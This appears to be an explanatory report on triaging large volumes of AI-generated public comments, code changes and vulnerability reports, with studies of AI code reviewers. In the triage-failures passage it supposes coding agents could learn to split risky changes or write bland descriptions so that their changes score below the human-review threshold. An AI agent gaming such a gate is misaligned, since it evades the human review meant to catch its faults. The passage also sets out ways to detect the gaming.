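Balla and colleagues' result suggests that officials can pick out detailed comments from among form letters. But the campaigns they studied predate AI that can write a plausible technical comment in seconds. If every participant in a campaign can send five pages with citations, officials can no longer use length and detail to decide what to read first.

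## Grouping comments so that people read each point once

An agency can avoid reading the same point thousands of times, even when length and detail no longer show which comments deserve attention. US law leaves some room for this. Texifter, a text-analysis company, quotes an earlier ACUS recommendation that agencies must consider every comment, but need not have a person read each of many identical or nearly identical ones. Comments that make the same point in different words are harder to handle, both legally and technically, and AI makes them easy to produce. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy and environmental plans drew many comments, often written with the help of automation and AI.

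### The procedure

Grouping works best when it starts with the most reliable comparison and uses less certain ones only on what remains.

1. Software removes exact copies. It ignores names, greetings, capital letters and spacing, keeps one copy of each text and counts the rest.
2. It finds near-copies by comparing overlapping sequences of words, which catches letters that people edited slightly.
3. It clusters the remaining texts by meaning.
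4. People read several representatives of each group and all the outliers, which are texts that fit no group well.
5. Staff record which comments went into each group, who read which of them, and where the final rule answers the point.

### Measuring how alike two comments are

The usual measure for the second step is Jaccard similarity. Split each comment into every run of three consecutive words, then divide the number of runs the two comments share by the number of different runs that appear in either:

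similarity = shared runs ÷ all different runs

Take these two sentences:

- Please withdraw this rule because it will hurt small farms.
- Please withdraw this rule because it will harm small farms.

Each has ten words and so eight three-word runs, starting with "please withdraw this". The first five runs match, but the last three do not because each contains "hurt" or "harm". There are 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different runs, so the similarity is 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45.

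That score is low for one changed word only because the sentences are so short. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word letter gives 195 ÷ 201, or 0.97. Changing every tenth word lowers the score to about 0.54, and changing every third word lowers it to zero, even if the meaning stays the same. An AI system asked to reword a letter can easily change that many words.

Comparing every pair of 100,000 comments would take about five billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. It puts all possible runs of text in a random order and notes which of a comment's runs comes first. The chance that two comments have the same first run equals their similarity. Repeating this with about a hundred different random orders gives each comment a short fingerprint, and the software only compares comments whose fingerprints partly match.

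The agency also has to choose a score above which two comments count as near-copies, and even a strict threshold can hide new information. Suppose someone signs a 200-word form letter and adds 20 words at the end about what happened at their clinic. The two texts share 198 of 218 runs, for a score of 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, the software files the comment with the copies, although the added words may be the only new information in the campaign. So the software should show a person the text that does not match.

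### 100,000 comments, with and without AI

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments: 94,000 are unedited copies of 12 form letters, and 6,000 are individually written. Removing exact copies leaves 6,012 texts. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 200 hours.

If a language model rewords every form letter, removing exact copies leaves all 100,000 texts, and reading them takes more than 3,300 hours. Comparing word sequences may not help much either.

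Clustering comments by meaning can recover most of the loss. A language model turns each comment into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. Another program then groups comments whose lists are close together. "It will hurt small farms" and "family growers would suffer" share no words but should end up near each other.

Assume that this puts 98% of the reworded letters into the right 12 groups, along with 600 of the individual comments that make much the same points. Officials read 50 comments from each group, the 1,880 letters that the software could not place and the other 5,400 individual comments:

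| | Letters sent unchanged | Letters reworded, exact copies removed | Letters reworded, clustered by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to read | 6,012 | 100,000 | 7,880 |
| Hours at two minutes each | 200 | 3,333 | 263 |
| Individual comments that nobody reads | 0 | 0 | About 596 |

The last row shows the drawback of this saving. Each group holds about 7,700 comments, so if officials choose 50 from each at random, any given comment has less than a 1% chance of being read. They would read about four of the 600 individual comments that the software had put with the campaigns.

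### How a group can hide a unique fact

Many of those 596 comments probably repeat what the letters say. But suppose one group complains that a new reporting form takes too long, and a pharmacist in that group adds that the form has no space for drugs sold in two strengths, so pharmacies will have to report false figures. Because most of the pharmacist's comment is about time, its embedding will be close to the middle of the group, and people who read the outliers won't find it either.

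Splitting comments into separate points before clustering should help, because the sentence about drug strengths can then be grouped separately from the complaint about time. *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a tool of roughly this kind. HHS used AI on comments about Head Start, a programme for young children from poor families, to produce tagged segments of comments and draft summaries for each topic.

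An agency could also give a language model each comment in a group along with the group's summary, and have the model list any points the summary leaves out. People would then read the lists. Computing time is cheap enough for software to process every comment, even when people can't read them all. The model would miss some points, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of the comments nobody read.

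### What ACUS recommended in 2021

ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-1 in June 2021, more than a year before AI chatbots came into wide use. It covers three kinds of comment, and one comment can belong to all three:

| Kind of comment | What it means | Main advice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Comments that arrive in large volumes, including organised copies | Group the copies, welcome joint letters with many signatures, and report the number of copies separately if resources allow |
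| Computer-generated | Software produced the substance of the comment | Label these comments or store them separately where feasible, use tests that check for a human sender, and disclose any reliance on them in the final rule |
| Falsely attributed | The comment carries the name of someone who did not send it | Let that person ask for its removal or for the agency to take their name off, and publish an anonymous version if the rule relies on it |

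The recommendation also says that the General Services Administration should provide a shared tool for finding duplicates, and that agencies may post only the parts of comments that differ. Posting only the differences would work well in the clinic example, because readers would still see the 20 added words. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) notes that the recommendation is not binding.

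The advice on computer-generated comments is now the least useful, because it depends on agencies identifying such comments, and checking that a sender is human does not stop that person from pasting in AI-written text. ACUS's advice that agencies list their specific questions in the proposal remains much more useful, because officials can sort the answers by question, and who or what wrote them matters less.

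Joint letters would save the most work, but organisers now have less reason to send them. Marcum and Haddad reported a fix to the regulations.gov comment counter. Since that fix, a joint letter with 5,000 signatures presumably adds only one to the total, while 5,000 separate copies add 5,000.

ACUS is returning to the subject with a request for information about how agencies process comments, published on 26 October 2026 and cited by Marcum and Paine. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the project covers how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, their use of contractors, and how they buy and use AI tools. The full membership will take up the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will be choosing tools without new advice for at least another year. Congress could act separately on a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that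 covers labelling mass comments and policies for considering computer-generated ones.

### Tests of the UK's Consult tool

The UK government has published unusually detailed results for Consult, a tool built by its Incubator for AI. Consult reads all the answers to a consultation question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes.

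Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned and corrected them where necessary. The evaluation measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewers accepted) and recall (the share of the reviewers' themes that Consult had found):

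F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. For comparison, if a reviewer thinks an answer has two themes and Consult found only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers and took a median of 23 seconds to check each answer.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, later used Consult on a much larger exercise. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results:

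| | Scottish consultation | Water review |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 2,000 | More than 50,000 |
| F1, Consult against people | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 |
| F1, people against people | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | 0.74 |
| Human checking | Every answer | 22 hours in total |

On this measure, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the Scottish score probably overstates the agreement, because the reviewers started from Consult's answers, and people often accept suggestions they would not have come up with themselves.

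The government's announcement about the water review also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison is unfair to the experts because Consult could match either group. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult matched both groups at once in at most 55% of cases, so it matched each group at most 69% of the time on average ((83 + 55) ÷ 2 = 69). The F1 scores are a better comparison, and Consult still scores higher on them.

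The time savings look real. Sorting the water responses took about two hours and cost £240, whereas Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of outside consultants at up to £100,000 per consultation. But at the Scottish pace, officials could check only about 3,400 answers in 22 hours, so they can't have checked more than a small part of the total. Officials in the Scottish test also had to work so hard to agree on the list of themes that the evaluators thought the process would not be sustainable.

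For grouping comments, Consult's errors matter more than its average score. In the Scottish test, it missed themes more often than it added wrong ones: reviewers added 1,671 missing themes and removed 763 wrong ones. Consult used the label "Other", meant for answers that raised something outside the list of themes, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or marked general disapproval, but others marked new points. Reviewers later found that Consult had identified most of the missing themes in an early list, before the process shortened it.

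Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes, which changed little after the corrections. On one question, Consult's top two themes swapped places, and on two of the six questions a single theme moved five places. The ranking is accurate enough for a minister who wants to know the main concerns. It is a poor test for US rulemaking, where a point that one person raises can require an answer, because a tool could rank every common theme correctly and still lose the pharmacist's comment.

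The water review reduced this risk by handling different types of responses in different ways. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. It merged campaign answers into the main analysis where the questions matched and considered the other campaign answers separately. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

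In May 2025 the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. But Consult is still running on only a small number of live consultations, and the Incubator for AI plans a wider release in 2027. The Department for Transport has its own tool, built with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that this tool cuts processing from months to hours for consultations that can draw more than 100,000 written answers.

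### AI tools in US agencies

US agencies have been trying this for several years. The CDO Council's *Comment Analysis* reports on a pilot by federal chief data officers that built tools to identify topics and group comments with similar meanings. The pilot concluded that the tools could help reviewers. Agencies have more recently begun using generative AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

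Sentiment is probably the least useful thing to extract from comments, because officials have to answer people's reasons, and a count of 10,000 opponents doesn't include any. Sorting comments by category is more useful, provided that people then read enough of each category to find its distinct arguments.

### The legal risk of missing one point

Former federal officials quoted in the Bloomberg report warn that courts may overturn agency actions that involved AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes similar concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

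If AI only sorts the comments and people write the answers, this opacity may matter less than it seems, because an agency that has answered every significant point can defend its rule with those answers, however it found the points. The agency is in much greater danger if it leaves a significant point unanswered. The person who raised the point can show a court the exact comment, and the agency has to show that it considered it. Explaining that software had grouped the comment with 7,700 others would probably not help.

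High average accuracy gives little protection here. Software that misplaces 1% of 100,000 comments misplaces 1,000 of them. An opponent needs only one that matters, and opponents with lawyers will look for it. An agency can lower the risk considerably by having people read every long or technical submission in full, as the Water Commission did. If campaigns start sending those in bulk, the agency will have to rely on software to pick out what is new in each.

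The record from the fifth step is the agency's main evidence. If a farmer claims that the agency ignored data about local wells, staff should be able to look up the comment, see which group it went into and why, find the official who read the passage about wells, and point to the reply in the final rule. They also need to keep the software version and settings they used, because a newer model might group the same comments differently.

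### Grouping changes to code

Some of this also applies to code review. Pull requests that fix the same bug belong together, and grouping can also show that several patches address symptoms of one design problem, as happened with DataFusion's query planner.

Mechanical edits are the best candidates for grouping. Suppose a company renames a function and an AI agent opens 300 pull requests to update the code that uses it. At the earlier planning figure of 8 minutes to open and check each change, reviewers would spend 40 hours before reading any code. Instead, the author can submit the script that makes the edits. A reviewer reads the script, and software reruns it to check whether it produces exactly the same 300 changes. If 285 match, people review the other 15 individually. At an hour for the script and 20 minutes for each exception, the review takes six hours.

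This works because one script produced all the edits and anyone can run it again. Similar wording is a much weaker reason to group changes. Replacing "over 18" with "18 or over" in a long change barely affects its similarity score, but it changes who can open an account. (One word can reverse a public comment too, but a person reading it would usually notice.)

Identical edits can have different effects depending on the code around them. Two pull requests might each delete the same line, which checks whether a user has permission to see a file. The line is redundant in one program because an earlier step already makes that check, but in the other it is the only check, so deleting it lets anyone read the file. Software that compares only the edits would rate them as identical, and a reviewer who approved the second pull request because the first was safe would let in a serious security hole.

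## Choosing which changes get human attention

Grouping saves time only when changes are alike, and most pull requests are not. A team that still has more changes than it can read carefully needs triage, which means sorting changes by risk or value to decide how much human attention, if any, each one gets.

### What a minute of reading is worth

Reviewers should spend each minute where it prevents the most expected harm:

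value per minute = chance of a serious fault × cost of the fault × gain in detection ÷ minutes of reading

The gain in detection is how much reading raises the chance of catching the fault before it does damage. If automated tests would catch it anyway, the gain is close to zero. Here are three changes with assumed numbers:

| Change | Chance of a fault | Cost | Gain in detection | Minutes | Value per minute |
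|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New refund rule in payment code | 2% | $50,000 | 50 points | 30 | $16.67 |
| New wording on an internal page | 10% | $100 | 50 points | 5 | $1.00 |
| Huge rewrite of the login system | 5% | $50,000 | 5 points | 240 | $0.52 |

The login rewrite comes last because four hours of reading would barely improve the odds of finding a fault in a change that large. Its expected loss, $2,500, is the largest, so a ranking by risk alone would have put it first. The author should split the rewrite, or the team should test it some other way.

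These numbers are guesses, but the ranking can stay the same even if they are far off. The refund rule would still come first if its actual chance of a fault were a tenth of the guess.

### How good a risk score has to be

Suppose 1,000 changes arrive and 10 of them contain a serious fault. Reviewers have time to read 200 changes properly and catch 60% of the faults in those 200. Or they can skim all 1,000, spending a fifth of the time on each, and catch 15% of the faults.

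| What reviewers do | Faulty changes they open | Detection rate | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 200 at random | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Skim all 1,000 | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Read the 200 with the highest risk scores | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |

Triage catches fewer faults than skimming only if the score puts fewer than 2.5 of the 10 faulty changes in the top 200. Reviewers catch 60% of the faults there, and 60% of 2.5 is 1.5, the number skimming catches. Picking 200 changes at random would include two faulty ones on average. If the score puts three in the top 200, reviewers catch 1.8, so even a poor score is worth using if it is somewhat better than chance. This result depends on skimming's low catch rate. If skimming caught 30% of faults, the score would have to put more than five in the top 200 for triage to catch more.

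Even with the good score, 5.2 of the 10 faults escape. Two are in changes that nobody opened, and the other 3.2 are in changes that someone read carefully and approved. Either a perfect score or a detection rate of 75% would raise the number of faults caught from 4.8 to 6.

### Signals that still work when AI writes the code

A team can estimate how much harm a fault would do from what the code touches and how easily the change can be undone. A mistake in a button's colour takes minutes to reverse, while a script that deletes customer records may do permanent damage. These signals work equally well for changes written by people and by AI.

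AI authorship does more damage to the signals of how likely a fault is. Good test coverage, meaning that tests run most of the changed code, is weaker evidence when one agent wrote both the code and the tests. If the agent wrongly assumes that prices include tax, its tests will probably make the same assumption and pass. Unusual changes are also harder to spot, because they can look routine when AI wrote them.

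An author's record loses the most reliability as a guide to which changes need human review, because the author can switch to an agent after earning it. Meta keeps a separate record for each stored set of instructions it gives its coding agent. This is a sensible replacement, though a new version of the underlying model could behave differently under the same instructions.

Kurup and Silyutin (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested predictors of risky changes at Amazon's Prime Video. The complexity of the code's structure was a much stronger predictor than the number of lines added or deleted, which is easy to measure but noisy. They left out data about individual developers, mainly for privacy, and this also avoids the problem with author records.

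### Risk scores in use

Since at least 2000, researchers have tried to predict which changes will cause trouble. Early public tools relied on simple measures such as the size of a change and the number of files it touched. *DRS-OSS* (2025) presents an open-source tool that also analyses the changed code and the author's description of the change, and can run on a single graphics processor.

Large companies adopted risk scores partly to avoid code freezes, when they blocked every change during periods such as the holiday season to prevent outages. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company that has tens of thousands of pull requests a day and has moved from freezes to decisions based on risk.

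In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues trained models at Meta on past changes that had caused severe faults. They wanted to stop a large share of the faults by holding back a much smaller share of changes. Their language models detected up to about 1.5 times as many faults as the simpler statistical model then in use.

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta uses the score now. They give an example of its performance in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes picks out 60% of those that cause production incidents. If serious faults followed the same pattern in the 1,000-change example, reviewers could read only the 100 riskiest changes and catch 3.6 faults in half the time.

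Kurup and Silyutin's best model found 83% of risky changes, with an F1 score of 0.81, which implies that about 79% of the changes it flagged were risky. The 79% figure would fall sharply in ordinary use, where faulty changes are rarer. Assuming half of the changes in their data were risky, the model would flag about 225 of the 1,000 changes in the example, including eight of the 10 faulty ones. That is close to the example's good score, even though only one flagged change in 27 would contain a serious fault.

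### Rules for auto-approval

A risk score can put changes in order for reviewers, or it can help decide which changes skip them. Meta now does the second on a large scale. Over one year, the average size of the changes its people merged roughly doubled and the number per developer rose 51%, while the share reviewed within a day fell. Its auto-approval system, RADAR, applies different rules depending on where a change comes from:

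| Source of the change | Conditions for merging without human review |
|---|---|
| A script that makes a fixed, fully specified edit | Someone has approved the script |
| An AI system making similar edits across the code | Each change passes the risk score and an AI reviewer |
| An AI agent following stored instructions | The same, plus a good record over 60 days and a daily limit |
| A person | Among the safest 5% by default, an eligible author, an AI reviewer's approval and further checks |

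The AI reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code. Changes to open-source code or to code covered by financial reporting law always go to a person. Approved changes from agents wait before merging so that someone can still object.

A good record means no production incidents in 60 days, few reverts, few rejections by people and some minimum number of merged changes. But instructions that cause an incident in one change out of 1,000 have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 changes without causing one. If they were then used for 2,000 changes a day, Meta's highest daily limit, they would cause about two incidents a day.

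RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and had a fiftieth of the incident rate. They also say Meta doubled the share of changes that could qualify on risk, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, without making safety worse, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after the increase.

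RADAR selects changes because they are unlikely to cause incidents, so the one-fiftieth figure is not strong evidence that skipping human review is safe. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, their incident rate is more than 13 times that of the remaining 90%, regardless of how they are reviewed. Selection could explain much of the gap in the same way. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random. A better test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for auto-approval to human reviewers and compare the incident rates of the two halves.

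A stronger argument for RADAR is that Meta's experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Judgements made in hindsight can be wrong, but this one is about what the missing reviews would have achieved.

Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% fall would bring it to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Time in review, including waiting, was 35% lower.

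These results come from a company with extensive automated tests and gradual releases that limit the damage from a bad change. A smaller company, like the one in He and colleagues' study that began auto-approving some changes, may not have these safeguards to the same degree.

### Sorting 100,000 software vulnerabilities

Software vulnerability triage shows how people set priorities when the number of vulnerabilities doubles within a year. Unlike most code review decisions, these decisions can also be compared with outcomes, because security researchers track which flaws attackers exploit.

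KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 new public vulnerability entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. It estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed steady. A company that fixed vulnerabilities in random order would fix about 70 for every one that attackers exploit.

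As with reverts, if the total doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a more reassuring comparison from Cisco's security researchers. Published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Either figure may be too low for recent flaws, since attacks can come months after publication. But according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which leaves less time for sorting.

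Severity scores alone are a poor way to choose what to fix first. They mostly estimate how bad an attack would be and leave out how likely one is. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which 85 were critical and attackers had exploited one. A score can also be wrong. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes an alert about the database program SQLite that had the maximum score of 10. US and Dutch authorities repeated it, but an AI system had invented the flaw, and SQLite's creator had to press for the alert's removal.

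### What the National Vulnerability Database analyses now

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database, which many security teams rely on for severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST used to try to analyse every entry, but submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and the backlog still grew. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would prioritise only entries that meet certain criteria.

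ITPro lists three groups of flaws that NIST prioritizes. Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited come first, and NIST aims to analyze them within one business day. The other two groups are flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in critical software, as defined by a 2021 executive order. Everything else still appears in the database, but is labeled "lowest priority" and has no scheduled analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

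The criteria are easy to apply without first studying the flaw, because they depend mainly on which product has the flaw and whether anyone has exploited it. But a flaw in software outside the two product groups gets priority only after someone has used it in a successful attack. NIST admits that it may miss some serious flaws and lets anyone request an analysis by email. The email option helps people who already suspect a problem, but many users rely on the database to tell them about one. *Two Months In* (2026) counted 13,441 new entries in the first two months and found that at least 5,099 of them, or 38%, had no analysis scheduled.

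### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Maintainers have a harder job than NIST because they have to repair the flaws. The AI company Anthropic searches open-source code for vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, and on 2 November the project's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), external reviewers had checked 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those. If they checked the most convincing ones first, a larger share of the rest will be false alarms.

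Anthropic's public record marked only 217 flaws as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares that with all 37,966 flaws and calls the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. VulnCheck itself had also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, so the record was incomplete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed fixes, which still left seven out of eight reported flaws without a confirmed fix by the end of November.

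Since October, Anthropic has also sent unreviewed AI reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to sort the reports themselves. According to VulnCheck, curl had published how it handled 34 such reports. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

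Anthropic is also shortening the time it gives maintainers to fix a flaw before making it public. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027. The company argues that flaws no longer stay secret for months because other people's models increasingly find the same ones. That seems right, but maintainers will have less freedom to choose the order of their work. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and the new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

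### How triage goes wrong

A risk score that works well on average can still miss the fault that matters most. Suppose nine of the 10 faults in the earlier example would cost $10,000 each, and the tenth, in a one-line configuration change scored as safe, would cost $1 million. Reading the top 200 changes prevents $48,000 of damage on average, while skimming everything prevents about $164,000. A team that counts the faults it catches would think triage was working well. It would notice the problem if it added up the cost of incidents from changes that nobody read, but only after a costly incident. Reviewers should therefore read some code, such as permission checks, whatever its score, and audit a sample of the changes scored as low-risk.

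Authors can shape changes to score low. Someone who wants a quick merge might split a risky change into harmless-looking parts, or write a bland description if descriptions affect the score. Agents could learn to do the same, without anyone intending it, if their developers train them to get changes merged. Simple rules are especially easy to get around. RADAR excludes stored instructions whose names contain certain words, such as "test", and renaming them would defeat that check.

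This kind of gaming would show up as a cluster of changes just below the threshold for human review. The team can see the cluster only if it compares changes with a fixed set of older ones, because percentiles recalculated every week always spread changes evenly. The team can also combine each author's recent changes to the same files and score them as one. If the combined change scores far higher than its parts, someone should read the parts together.

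Training data can also bias the score. A score trained on faults that reviewers caught will be high mainly where reviewers used to look. Code that nobody examined has few known faults, so it scores low and gets even less attention. Training on incidents, as Meta does, avoids some of this bias, but it misses mistakes that reviewers always caught before they caused an incident. The training data then contains no evidence that such changes are risky, and the mistakes get through once the company stops reviewing them. This would show up as unfamiliar kinds of incident in categories that recently lost human review and still score low. Sending a small random share of low-scoring changes to reviewers would reveal some of these mistakes earlier and provide better data for retraining.

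Finally, people can lose their understanding of code that they no longer review. Adams and colleagues analysed how review spreads knowledge at Meta and judged the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review. They warn that this may change as auto-approval expands. For each part of the code, a team can count the people who wrote a change by hand or gave one a substantive review in the past year. If that number drops to one or zero, or incidents there start taking longer to fix, the code is no longer low-risk, even if faults are as rare as before, because each fault is now harder to repair.

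## Using AI reviewers

A team that can't read everything can give some of the checking to an AI reviewer, an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects proposed changes. Whether this improves review depends largely on the job the team gives the AI. A tool that misses half of all faults can still be useful to human reviewers, but it would do a poor job of deciding on its own which changes to accept.

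### What an AI reviewer does with a change

An AI reviewer usually starts when someone opens a pull request. It receives the changed lines and the author's description, and many newer ones can also search the rest of the repository and run the code. It lists possible problems, checks them again to discard the weak ones, ranks the rest by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. Some also give a verdict on the whole change.

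*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the code reviewer OpenAI built for its own engineers. Letting the model search the repository and run code helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. This seems to conflict with *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), in which all eight models tested did worse as they received more of the surrounding code. The results may differ because Kumar supplied the extra material in advance, while OpenAI's model could look up what it needed.

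Teams use AI reviewers in four main roles:

| Role | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Summarises the change and answers the reviewer's questions | The reviewer, who still reads the code |
| Suggesting | Drafts review comments | The reviewer, who posts, edits or drops them |
| Filtering | Comments before any person looks, so that the author can fix problems first | The author, then a reviewer |
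| Approving alone | Accepts or rejects the change | No person |

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one company. Of those asked about using AI in their own reviews, 79% used it to understand changes, which was the most common use. Forty-six percent picked which of its comments to post, and 23% had let it post comments without checking them first.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced reported bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave 174 of those pull requests to nine AI reviewers. The best two found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

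The one-third figure isn't comparable with the 50% that people managed in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. Every fault in this benchmark had already got past whatever checks the project used, so the test leaves out the faults that human reviewers caught. Finding a third of what remained would be quite valuable. The best AI reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, did better on severe faults, finding almost half of them. Newer models have since overtaken both.

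Kumar tested the reverse, measuring how many of the issues flagged by human reviewers the models also found. Given only the changed lines, the models found 15 to 31%. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) examined reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions, and AI reviewers missed most of the faults there too.

In the most recent study, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave the Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the repository and run code, and had to accept or reject each patch.

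Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at the highest of the three effort settings tested. The largest model, Opus, accepted 47% at medium effort and rejected only two of the 35 correct patches. Suppose 1,000 patches arrive and 167 are wrong, about the share in the researchers' source data. At those rates, Opus would approve 79 wrong patches and reject the other 88, along with about 48 correct ones. This would roughly halve the number of wrong patches, but about one in 11 approved patches would still be wrong.

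These results may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them could have been right. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer as a gate, so the unflattering result doesn't serve their commercial interest.

### Comments that people act on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code edits that AI agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested.

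However, the agents made far more suggestions than the human reviewers, 88,011 against 25,673. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Authors therefore got about as many useful edits from the agents as from people, but had to look through more than three times as many suggestions to find them.

The researchers also examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to. Of these, 28.7% were wrong. In another 24%, the author fixed the problem differently, so the adoption rate understates how often the AI found a real problem. The AI suggestions that authors adopted added slightly more code and complexity than those adopted from people.

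More than 95% of the AI agents' comments pointed out faults in the code or suggested improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were instead attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. An AI reviewer that rarely asks such questions won't help much in deciding whether a change should be made.

Companies that sell AI reviewers report better figures from their own use. OpenAI's reviewer checks every internal pull request, and Trębacz and colleagues say that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The most comparable figure in the open-source data is 24.5%, the share of agent-started conversations about human-written code that led to a related change. OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, which may explain part of the difference.

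Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announces an AI review tool that the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests. It reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This mainly shows that the AI comments on many changes, since this report has so far called a review substantive only if a person comments. The paper also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this is a weak measure of accuracy because engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. In one case the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken logins to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem.

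### Faster decisions, but no better reviews

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI reviewers in use. It follows 207 open-source projects through 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, from before AI reviewers arrived until agents were in regular use. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand changed lines. In projects that waited and then adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. It did not change significantly in projects that had used AI heavily from the beginning.

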